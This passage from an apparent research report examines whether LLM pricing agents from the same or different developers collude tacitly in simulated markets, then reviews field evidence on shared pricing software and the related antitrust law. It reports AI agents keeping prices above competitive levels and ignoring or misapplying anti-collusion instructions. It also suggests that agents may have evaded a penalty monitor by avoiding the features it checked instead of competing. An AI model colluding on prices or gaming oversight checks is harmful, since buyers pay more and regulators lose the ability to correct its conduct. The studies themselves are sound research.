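| **DeepSeek and GPT** | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.91 |
| **One of each** | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.94 |

Prices in homogeneous markets differed widely by model. Claude firms settled on a price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 periods and kept it. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price, and the other half ended between 1.6 and 2.2. In 14 of 20 runs, GPT prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that most customers bought nothing and profits collapsed. GPT's negative index therefore does not mean that buyers got low prices.

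Four of the Gemini markets had a similar problem. All the firms opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. But the demand formula implies that a firm would have earned about 15 times as much in that period by cutting its price to 1.90. The prices stayed high because the agents had not tried lower ones.

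### What mixing did to profits and prices

The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in homogeneous ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Results varied widely between combinations of models. Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the homogeneous markets of the same models. The index was 0.25 higher for Gemini with DeepSeek and 0.16 higher for Gemini with Claude, but 0.38 lower for the market with all four models.

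These comparisons need caution, because seven tests at the usual 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. In Lee's main test, none of the seven effects is significant after correcting for multiple tests. In a second test, which compares the ranks of the runs instead of their averages, Lee reports that the reduction with all four models remains significant after correction (p = 0.049). The increase for Gemini with Claude should too, because its uncorrected p-value in that test was 0.003, and multiplying by seven gives 0.02. The evidence is stronger for differences between homogeneous markets. Claude and Gemini markets were each more collusive than DeepSeek and GPT markets, and all four differences are significant after correction.

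The collusion index measures profits, so it misses part of mixing's effect on buyers. Averaged over the rows of the table, the price was 2.08 in homogeneous markets and 1.72 in mixed ones, and the buyers' index was 0.17 and 0.55, respectively. Buyers did considerably better in mixed markets, although the firms' profits were not clearly lower. Lee did not test this difference, and most of it comes from GPT, whose homogeneous market had the highest average price. Without the markets that include GPT, the average price is 1.90 in homogeneous markets and 1.82 in mixed ones.

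### Why the firm that leads prices up earns less

Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Both prices are above the monopoly level, so the market price fell at first. For about 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut one of these firms, the firm cut its own price roughly half the time. After that, these firms almost stopped reacting. Gemini changed its price in only 8% of periods and Claude in 3%, and the market stayed near whatever price it had reached.

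Gemini pushed prices up because it opened at the highest price and stopped at the highest price. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average (2.74) but ended lower, so the opening price alone does not explain the outcome. DeepSeek kept cutting, and Claude followed it down, then stopped reacting. As a result, Claude paired with DeepSeek ended at 1.56, and Gemini paired with DeepSeek ended at 1.82.

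Gemini firms earned less than the DeepSeek firms they competed with, although they helped to create the profits of both. Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek firms 1.79. In the standard market, a firm that charges 0.06 less makes e^(0.06/0.25) = 1.27 times as many sales as its rival. Its profit on each sale is 7% smaller, so it earns about 18% more overall. Across the actual runs, the difference in profit was 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

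The difference lasted because Gemini rarely retaliated. After period 30, it cut its price in the period following a new undercut only 22% of the time. A Gemini firm that matched 1.79 would have earned about 12% more if nobody else had reacted. Keeping its price higher was therefore more profitable only if matching would have set off further cuts.

Lee connects this to an older theory of price leadership, in which the leader keeps the price high by selling less, while the followers charge slightly less and sell more. In the six markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. All six differences remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

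Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern between copies of one model with different set-ups, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One copy of Gemini 3 Flash chose a single price each period and ended up at the highest allowed price. The other assigned probabilities to different prices. In the last 100 periods, it matched the first copy's price two-thirds of the time, charged one step less the rest of the time, and earned 66% of the profit.

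Either firm can gain under the same set-up. In another market, both copies of Gemini chose single prices, but one saw the full price history and the other saw a summary. The copy with the summary earned 86% of the profit. When Bichler and colleagues repeated this with GPT-5.6 Terra at moderate reasoning, the copy with the full history earned 96% of the profit. Each result comes from a single run.

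### Why two GPT firms stop a market from settling

Markets without GPT settled in 102 of 120 runs, and markets with GPT settled in 11 of 100. Among markets without GPT, the number of different models made little difference, as 52 of 60 homogeneous runs and 50 of 60 mixed runs settled.

GPT's notes consisted mostly of a rule to stay near the rivals' prices and adjust if the gap grew too large. They contained no profit calculations. The rule does not set a target price, so two GPT firms follow whichever firm moved last. Their partners treat each small price change as information about the market and respond, which gives the GPT firms another reason to move. Every GPT firm in the experiment was still changing its price after period 30, whereas a third of Gemini firms and two-fifths of Claude firms never changed theirs again.

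The constant price changes cost GPT firms money. When the two models shared a market, their average prices were close (2.07 for GPT and 2.05 for Gemini), but GPT firms had a collusion index of 0.17, compared with 0.52 for Gemini firms. GPT firms tended to set their prices too high just after a partner had cut its price and too low just after a partner had raised it.

### Which model a firm would choose

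We can use Lee's results to examine which models profit-seeking firms would pick. Suppose two companies each own two of the four firms and choose one model for both. The table shows the collusion index of the two firms using the row's model when the other two use the column's model.

| | Rivals use Gemini | Rivals use Claude | Rivals use DeepSeek | Rivals use GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
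| **Claude** | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| **GPT** | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

A company earns the most by using Claude if its rival uses Gemini, and by using Gemini if its rival uses any other model. The only Nash equilibrium in which neither company randomises its choice of model is therefore for one to use Gemini and the other Claude. This pairing produces the most collusive market in the experiment and leaves buyers no better off than a monopoly would. The company using Gemini earns slightly less than its rival but would earn less still if it switched.

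This calculation uses averages of 20 runs, and some of the differences, such as 0.95 versus 0.87, are too small to rely on. It still shows how firms could choose different models to earn higher profits, and how a price leader can accept the smaller share.

### Differences in patience, data and algorithm

Keppo and colleagues kept the model the same in most of their experiments and varied other things. Their theory starts from the patience condition for tacit collusion, which each firm must meet separately, so one impatient firm is enough to break an arrangement. They then allow for a rival that notices a price cut only with probability ρ in each period. Keeping the high price is worthwhile if

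δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_C + ρ(π_C − π_N))

Given the profits in the two-firm test market, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.39 to deter a firm from cutting its price if the rival always notices the cut, 0.56 if the rival notices half the time, and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. A firm therefore has a reason to undercut a rival that can't see its prices.

The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition. Keppo and colleagues then repeated some of them using GPT-5-mini, with five runs each. The table shows how far the average price was above the competitive level.

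| | DeepSeek-R1 version | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Two patient copies** | 22% | 57% |
| **Two short-term copies** | about 0% | −29% |
| **One patient, one short-term** | 10% | 36% |
| **One copy can't see the rival's prices** | 7% | 42% |
| **Language model and a Q-learner that no longer learns** | 2% | not tested |
| **Language model and a Q-learner that still learns** | 8% | not tested |
| **Larger and smaller version** | 21% | not tested |

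In Keppo and colleagues' results, replacing one patient agent with a short-term one lowered prices, and replacing the second lowered them further. These results suggest that impatience lowers prices, which is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that differences in patience themselves disrupt collusion. A market with one patient and one short-term copy of the DeepSeek model ended at 10%, about halfway between the results for two short-term copies and two patient ones. With GPT-5-mini, the mixed market ended well above the halfway point of 14%. Buyers would gain most if both firms were equally impatient.

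The GPT-5-mini results are also less favorable to diversity than they look. The monopoly price in this market is only 31% above the competitive price, so two patient copies charged far more than the price that would maximize their joint profit. If both firms charged the average price, their collusion index would be only about 0.14. With one patient and one short-term copy, the lower price would raise the index to about 0.96, so buyers paid less but the firms came closer to monopoly profits.

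In one run with two copies of the DeepSeek model, the copy that could not see its rival's prices stayed at about 1.60 while the other charged 1.55 and took some of its customers. This fits the theory. But Keppo and colleagues did not test two copies that both lacked this data, so the fall from 22% to 7% could come from having less information rather than different information. Bichler and colleagues' experiments suggest that having less information is the cause, since hiding the rival's price from both copies roughly halved the price index.

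The strongest evidence that a difference between algorithms itself matters comes from pairing a language model with a Q-learner, the simple learning algorithm that Calvano and colleagues studied. Two language models can collude, and so can two Q-learners that have learned together. When Keppo and colleagues paired one of each, prices did not settle within 1,000 periods in any run. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learner's price kept jumping between levels, and the language model eventually cut its own.

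Even here, collusion may break down because the partner is unfamiliar rather than because it uses a different kind of algorithm. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also lost most of their collusive profits against Q-learners from a separate training run, and needed far more than 1,000 periods to recover part of them.

Other algorithms can be easier to collude with. Bichler and colleagues had a language model compete against a rule that raises its price one step after each period with a sale and lowers it one step after each period without one. The model matched the rule's price from the third period onward. Because both firms then made sales, the rule kept raising its price, and both reached the highest allowed price in period 21.

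Even without collusion, buyers can also do worse in a mixed market than in one where both firms use the same model. In Bichler and colleagues' market, buyers received 95% of the gains from trade when both firms used copies of a model that were given only summaries of their own results, but 72% to 84% when one such copy faced a standard learning algorithm. The standard algorithms were slow to lower their prices, so the model could undercut them while still charging more than it did against its own copy.

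**Model size.** A 32-billion-parameter model and a related 14-billion-parameter model ended up charging 21% above the competitive price, almost as much as two copies of the larger model. They took about 458 periods to converge on a price, compared with 195 for the two copies. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader whose steady prices the smaller one could follow.

This leader, the larger model, charged the lower price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, it averaged 1.82 during the first 344 periods, while the smaller model averaged 1.89. The larger model later settled at about 1.75 and the smaller one near 1.80. At those prices, the larger model earns about 15% more. Lee's result that leaders earn less therefore applies to firms that keep the highest price, not to every firm that others imitate.

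### Firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared same-model and mixed pairs in another kind of market. Two firms each chose how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers rated market division in each run relative to the Nash equilibrium, from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

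Pairs using the same model averaged 3.20 for Grok-4 Fast, 2.93 for GPT-5 Mini and 2.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three mixed pairs of these models averaged between 2.93 and 3.60. Each pair had 15 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no evidence that using different companies' models reliably prevented the firms from dividing the market, or that identical models divided it more.

A high rating does not necessarily mean high prices. The experiment replicated work by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm often made about 80 units of the product that cost it less to make and 5 of the other. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total output, and the cost per unit was 40 for one firm and 50 for the other. A total output of 85 gives a price of 57.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the lower-cost firm would make about 47 units of each product and the other firm about 27, for a price of 63.3.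 Dividing the market here gave buyers lower prices than competition would have, but left them dependent on one main supplier for each product.

### Prohibitions and penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested two ways to prevent market division. The first was a notice in the prompt that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. It lowered the average rating only from 3.10 to 3.02, but among pairs of GPT-5 Mini the rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

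The second was a separate program that checked the firms' output and market shares every round. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a firm's profits, and finally suspensions. Firms could regain good standing by spreading their output across both products. The average rating fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with severe division fell from 50% to 5.6%. The improvement appeared in all six pairs, whether or not the firms shared a model.

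The reasoning behind it is that collusion stops paying if

probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $100 per round and the program detects this 40% of the time, the penalty must be at least $250 to cancel the expected gain. This calculation does not assume that the agents respect the rule.

However, the program checked for concentrated market shares and specialised firms, and the researchers rated the runs on the same two features. The notices even included advice to diversify. The agents may therefore have learned to avoid the features that triggered fines without learning to compete.

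Whether a prohibition on collusion works seems to depend on the model and the market. Keppo and colleagues told two patient copies of GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, and their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. The prohibition did not stop the same model from colluding in the market with two products, possibly because a firm in a pricing game can comply by charging less, whereas a firm in the two-product market had to produce more of the product that was expensive for it to make.

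A weaker model can misapply an instruction to avoid collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 charged 1.67 on average when told to maximise profit, and 1.90 when also told to avoid collusion. Yet their collusion index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, so someone who looked only at profits would have thought the instruction had worked. A larger model, GPT-5.4, followed such prompts better.

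The same paper tested fines chosen by another copy of the small model, and these hardly changed the average price (1.64). The fines were generally a few percent of profits, compared with at least 35% in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, so they may have been too small.

### Reconciling the three studies

Lee and, separately, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave all firms the same instructions and data and changed only the model. Neither study found that mixing models reliably reduced collusion. Most of Keppo and colleagues' comparisons changed a firm's goal, the data it could see or how its algorithm learned, and prices fell in those cases. Two shops that buy from different AI companies but enter the same goal and competitor data may therefore collude as much as two shops with one supplier. If one shop is pursuing quick sales, the two can compete harder even when they share a supplier.

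A new model's effect on prices depends on its disposition and on the models already in the market. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82, while adding DeepSeek to a Gemini market lowered it from 2.29 to 1.82. Making a market more diverse can therefore either hurt or help buyers.

This also explains why both predictions can be partly right. Different models sometimes fail to find a common price, as happened in the markets with GPT. But models can agree without reasoning similarly if one charges a steady high price and the others stay close to it.

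### Small models and simplified markets

Lee's ranking of the four models is unlikely to hold for other models from the same companies. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports a collusion index of 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two-firm markets, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 colluded considerably, whereas the much smaller OpenAI model in Lee's experiment never settled on a price. The wording of the prompt can also matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Lee also used, scored 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with another.

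Even identical settings can give different results. Lee collected the data in two batches on consecutive days. The index for Gemini with GPT was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. Chance or an unannounced change to one of the models could explain the difference.

In Lee's market, all firms had the same costs and equally good products, demand never changed, and everyone saw every price. Real markets differ in these respects, and a firm with lower costs has its own reason to undercut a leader. The agents also set prices without human approval. A manager who noticed that a rival kept charging a few cents less might overrule the advisor long before period 150, which would remove DeepSeek's advantage over Gemini.

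## Shared pricing software in real markets and in competition law

Landlords, hotels and petrol stations have bought pricing software from outside vendors for years, so economists can study its effects in real markets. Most of this software forecasts demand and calculates a price from the forecast, and is not a language model. But its vendors often serve competitors in the same town, so it is the closest real-world counterpart to rivals sharing an AI advisor.

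### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change in real time, so the researchers had detailed price records and the software could track competitors' prices closely.

No public record shows which stations bought pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set prices. In a summary of the study, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, list four measures: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About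 20% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Stations that adopted the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise software for reasons unrelated to one station's local market. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some stations had adopted, but they were almost 40% higher when all had adopted than when none had.

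Better demand forecasts alone do not easily explain this pattern, because they should also have raised margins at stations without local competitors, which did not happen. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. This delay would fit algorithms that gradually learned not to undercut each other. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to respond to a price increase.

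Such a response alone does not meet the standard for punishment that Tran and Yu applied to language models. If a brand changed its pricing strategy in 2017 for reasons unrelated to the software, the method could also misclassify its stations as adopters, and the researchers would then attribute the higher margins to software.

The study cannot show whether similarity between stations' software mattered, because the researchers did not know which software each station used. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software to find out.

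### American rental housing

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to identify which pricing software each property manager used. They matched this to rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. RealPage's YieldStar and the Rainmaker Group's LRO dominated the market until 2017, with similar shares. Both products recommended rents, and managers reportedly accepted RealPage's recommendations 80% to 90% of the time.

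Some of the effect came from responding faster to demand. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and filled more flats than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Coordination between landlords would not explain the lower rents in the recession, but it could have contributed to the higher rents in the recovery.

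Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods to separate the two explanations. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If the software had only improved their response to demand, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. The share of buildings using the competing product had no statistically significant effect.

Because rising costs could produce the same pattern, Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how renters choose between buildings. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) quotes two estimates from an earlier version of their paper. A typical building loses about 4.8% of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but demand falls by only about 1.9% if all buildings do the same. Landlords who maximise their joint profit therefore charge more than landlords who compete.

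Calder-Wang and Kim found that joint profit maximisation fitted the data better than competition did, both among users of YieldStar and among users of LRO. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of about 4.2 million flats in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for 4.2 million flats comes to nearer $1.3 billion.

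The Council of Economic Advisers' estimate was much higher, at $70 a month per flat and $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The Council took its demand estimates from Calder-Wang and Kim, so its figure is not independent confirmation. A PYMNTS article drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol gives a reason the effect might be small. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor, so landlords gain little by coordinating.

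Calder-Wang and Kim did not see the algorithms, and they use "coordination" to mean only that rents were consistent with joint profit maximisation. Pooling information might also change the rents landlords charge, even without collusion. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a method to test whether better information alone could explain the rents.

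This is the best field evidence that customers can benefit when rivals use different advisors. But the two products had both different algorithms and separate databases for their users' data, and the study does not show which difference kept users of one from coordinating with users of the other. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but kept the databases separate, and the purchase did not significantly change rents. This suggests that common ownership of two advisors does not necessarily lead to coordinated pricing.

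### Pooled confidential data

Shared software could raise prices because the vendor pools its clients' confidential data, because it designs one algorithm for competing clients, or because the clients receive similar predictions without any contact. These three risks apply to very different degrees when rivals use the same general-purpose AI model.

The US government's case against RealPage concerned pooled data. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's YieldStar software and its successor collected landlords' rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used them to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. The government also alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, tended to push rents up.

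In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, Harrington (2026) explains why such a vendor would be good at running a cartel. It receives its clients' actual prices, so it would notice cheating almost at once, and it could threaten to withdraw its service from a cheater. But Harrington doubts that sharing data is itself a sign of collusion. A hotel may want better pricing advice whether or not its competitors subscribe, and it could hardly work out their data from the prices the vendor recommends.

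A general-purpose chatbot that keeps its clients' conversations separate doesn't pool data in this way. The same risk would arise if the developer trained the model on those conversations or let it use one client's files when advising another.

### A vendor with competing clients

The British competition authority warned in 2018 that prices could rise if much of an industry used one algorithm. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, tested this concern in a model where the vendor only wants to earn as much as possible from selling its software. Two firms sell competing products, and the first firm's sales are

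a − bp₁ + dp₂

where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. The strength of demand, a, varies around an average of μ, and only a firm with suitable software can adjust its price to it. Each unit costs c to make. If both firms developed their own software, each would charge

(a + bc)/(2b − d)

If demand varies enough, the vendor sells to both firms, and its software charges

(μ + bc)/(2b − d) + (a − μ)/(2(b − d))

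The average price is the same whether firms use their own software or the vendor's, but the vendor's price reacts more strongly to demand. In Harrington's example, where b = 1, d = 0.6, c = 10, and a is spread evenly between 80 and 120, prices range from about 64 to 93 with the firms' own software and from about 54 to 104 with the vendor's. The average is about 79 in both cases, whereas a monopolist would charge 130 on average.

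The vendor avoids raising the average price because firms would then be willing to pay less for the software. If one firm has the software, a higher average price makes it more attractive for a rival to go without it and undercut that firm. Larger price swings don't have this drawback, because a firm without the software can't see the changes in demand and can respond only to the average price.

Buyers still lose, because lower prices when demand is weak do not make up for higher prices when it is strong. In the example, buyers' total gain from their purchases falls by only about 0.7%, and the firms' profits before paying the vendor rise by only about 0.3%.

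Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, reach the same conclusion about average prices when firms can ignore the vendor's recommendations but the vendor threatens to stop serving those that do. They disclose that a defendant in litigation over such software had retained Harrington.

If RealPage had behaved like the vendor in these models, average rents should not have been higher where more landlords used its software. In *An economic test for an unlawful agreement*, Harrington (2025) proposes that if average prices rise with the share of firms using the software, this is evidence that the firms have an agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods provides some evidence of an agreement, although shared cost increases could also explain their results.

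The developer of a general-purpose model has much less reason to design it around one market, because the developer's revenue hardly depends on how well two competing petrol stations do with the model's advice.

### Similar predictions without any contact

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) shows how similar advisors could harm customers even if nobody pools data and no vendor coordinates prices. In its model, two firms sell the same product, and each uses an algorithm to decide which customers to offer a discount.

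Suppose two ride-hailing companies each earn $3 on a ride at the full fare and $1 on a discounted ride. Three-quarters of customers will pay the full fare if they have to, and the others will ride only at a discount. Each company's algorithm predicts a customer's type correctly 70% of the time, and the company offers a discount when its algorithm predicts the customer needs one. If only one company offers a discount, 10% of the customers who would pay the full fare take the more expensive ride anyway, perhaps because they check only one app.

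| | Independent errors | Identical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers willing to pay the full fare who pay it** | 53% | 70% |
| **Discount-only customers who get a ride** | 91% | 70% |
| **Each company's profit per customer** | $0.89 | $0.99 |

If the two algorithms' errors are independent, a customer who will buy only at a discount fails to find one only when both algorithms are wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. This rises to 30% if their predictions are identical, because both are then wrong whenever one is. Identical predictions also make customers who are willing to pay the full fare less likely to find a discount.

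Jo and colleagues prove that customers always do worse as the algorithms' errors become more correlated, provided that both firms still find it best to follow the predictions. Whether the firms gain depends on how price-sensitive the customers are. Let σ be the share of customers willing to pay the high price who choose it when the other firm is cheaper, θ the share of all customers willing to pay it, and R the ratio of the high profit to the low one. The firms gain from correlation if

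σ < (Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1))

In the example, the threshold is about 0.42, well above the actual 0.1. Whether a company charges the full fare or offers a discount, it prefers a rival that charges the full fare. A company charging the full fare would otherwise lose most of its customers, and this concern matters more when customers are quick to switch.

Firms may even prefer a less accurate algorithm if it makes their predictions match. If both companies in the example shared an algorithm that was right 60% of the time, each would earn $0.90 per customer, slightly more than with two independent algorithms that were right 70% of the time. But neither would gain by switching to the less accurate algorithm alone, so both would have to switch.

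Jo and colleagues tested this idea on Californian census data. Two simulated firms predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, each training on a different half of the data. They could use random forests, which were more accurate, or logistic regression, whose errors were more alike. For some combinations of prices and customer behaviour, both firms earned more with logistic regression, though it was less accurate. The incomes were real, but the prices and purchases were simulated, and nobody has measured this effect in an actual market.

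The economic model is also simple, with only two prices and firms that know how accurate and how correlated their algorithms are. Still, it describes rivals who use the same general-purpose AI model better than explanations based on pooled data or a vendor's design do. Two companies that gave the same AI model the same facts about a customer would probably receive similar predictions. Harrington's test would not detect the problem, because each company in the example offers discounts as often when the errors are correlated as when they are not. Customers pay more only because those who are denied a discount at one company are less likely to find one at the other.

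### When shared software amounts to an agreement

The main American cartel law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A firm may watch its competitors' prices and follow them, so tacit collusion is generally legal. Plaintiffs who sue over shared software often allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub and its clients are the spokes. They must also show an agreement among the clients, which lawyers call the rim.

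Two firms that separately subscribe to a public AI model each have a contract with its developer but may have no agreement with each other. Jo and colleagues think firms are unlikely to break the law if each chooses the same model because it is the best one for its business. A firm that chose a worse model to match its rival would be at greater legal risk, since courts treat actions against a firm's own interest as possible evidence of a conspiracy. But its motive would be hard to prove, because the firm could say it chose the model for its price or convenience.

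Some lawyers favor a broader idea of agreement. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that algorithmic tacit collusion can count as agreement even without shared intent or confidential information, if an inefficient mechanism makes it possible and a court could practicably remedy it. American enforcers have also argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for their starting prices, even if their final prices differ (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025).

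### Court cases and legislation in late 2026

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). Courts have also approved settlements with the landlords Greystar and LivCor, but WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's case remains active.

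Under the settlement, RealPage generally may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It must also let landlords reject its recommendations, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years. These terms bind RealPage and would not apply to landlords who each ask a public chatbot about their own buildings.

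One term restricts more than the use of confidential data. If a building has too little history of its own, RealPage can use an artificial demand curve made without non-public data. Competing buildings with different owners are not allowed to use the same curve, because that would help align their rents. The term therefore requires a small amount of diversity, and the same reasoning would also apply to rivals who rely on the same public model.

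*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) concerned Las Vegas hotels that used the same software to recommend room rates. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the guests' lawsuit in August and refused to rehear the case in December. The guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, so the court considered only whether the hotels' separate licences with the vendor restrained trade. Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) concludes from the ruling that separate adoption of similar pricing tools is not enough for a violation. The court's reasoning would protect rivals who independently subscribe to the same general-purpose model.

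In July 2026, the appeals court for the Third Circuit allowed a similar lawsuit against six casino-hotels in Atlantic City to continue. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the lower court had found no allegation that the hotels pooled their data. The appeals court read the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's non-public data together with its competitors', but did not decide whether this was true. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the Supreme Court might take up the issue. The two rulings addressed different claims, so they conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Neither ruling gives much support to a plaintiff who alleges only that rivals used the same public model.

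**California's AB 325**, in force since January 2026, covers software that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The data need not be confidential, so a public model that advises two shops using each other's advertised prices could qualify. But the law prohibits using such software as part of an anticompetitive agreement or coercing others to follow its prices, and rivals who merely use the same model would do neither. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

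**New York's rental-pricing law**, S. 7882, took effect in December 2025 and applies only to housing. It covers software that collects and analyses data from several landlords and recommends rents. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations can break the law without communicating with other landlords. The law probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that sees only one landlord's figures, but it might cover a chatbot that gathers several landlords' rents before recommending a rent.

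**European law** prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the operator of a booking system had sent Lithuanian travel agencies a message announcing a limit on discounts. The EU's highest court ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Rivals who only use the same general-purpose model receive no such message, so existing law would probably not cover them. Clark and Ershov also conclude that a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software is legal in most jurisdictions.

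European enforcers have not yet acted on the petrol-station evidence. Harrington wrote in January 2026 that there were no cases about pricing software in petrol markets, although authorities in Brazil and Canada were investigating. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that stronger evidence of harm could justify requiring firms accused of collusion to prove that their algorithms did not contribute to it, and making software suppliers legally responsible.

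### Disclosure, data limits and required diversity

**Disclosure duties** would show which firms share software, which is the main information missing from the German study. Regulators could then compare markets where competitors use the same product with markets where they use different ones. But Jo and colleagues warn that announcing one's choice of model may invite rivals to choose the same one, so publishing this information could lead more firms to share software. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid this. The reports would need to include the prompts and data each firm gives its model, since copies of the same model with different prompts can set very different prices in laboratory markets.

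Clark and Ershov also suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets to see whether they punish price cuts. Such a test could catch an obvious problem, but an algorithm's behaviour also depends on its competitors.

Limits on shared data address the practice with the strongest evidence of harm, and a monitor can check whether a vendor complies. But they may make software respond less well to demand, which would have hurt some renters in the recession, when users of the software charged lower rents. The Cato Institute (2026) emphasises such benefits and argues that more accurate prices also guide investment. RealPage's settlement compromises by allowing training on older data. McQuade (2025) similarly recommends laws that target the critical features of rental-pricing schemes without overburdening the others. However, limits on confidential data would not stop two firms from receiving the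 same prediction from a public model.

Requiring firms to use different algorithms would directly address identical predictions. Calder-Wang and Kim's results partly support this approach, since they found coordination only among users of the same product. In Jo and colleagues' model, firms can earn more when their errors are correlated, so they may not choose different algorithms voluntarily.

Requiring competitors to use different brands of AI model could achieve little. Different companies' models share many errors, and mixing models did not reliably lower prices in laboratory markets. A regulator would also have to decide which firm may use the best model, and the other firms' customers could get worse service.

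Competition between vendors could provide some variety without such a rule. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, argues that a vendor that recommended inflated prices would risk being undercut by another developer's software, and that clients can customise what they buy. This depends on having several vendors, but after RealPage bought LRO, over 95% of the landlords who used pricing software were RealPage customers. Blocking such mergers would preserve some diversity without dictating which advisor each firm uses, but competitors could still all choose the same one.

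## Negotiation between parties with similar advisors

Competitors can set prices without each other's consent, but a buyer and a seller have to agree. Both gain from a deal, yet they want different terms, and each hides its limit price, which is the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept.

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle won't sell for less than $60 and a buyer won't pay more than $100. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. These gains add up to $40 at any price in this range, so a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. If they fail to agree, both gain nothing.

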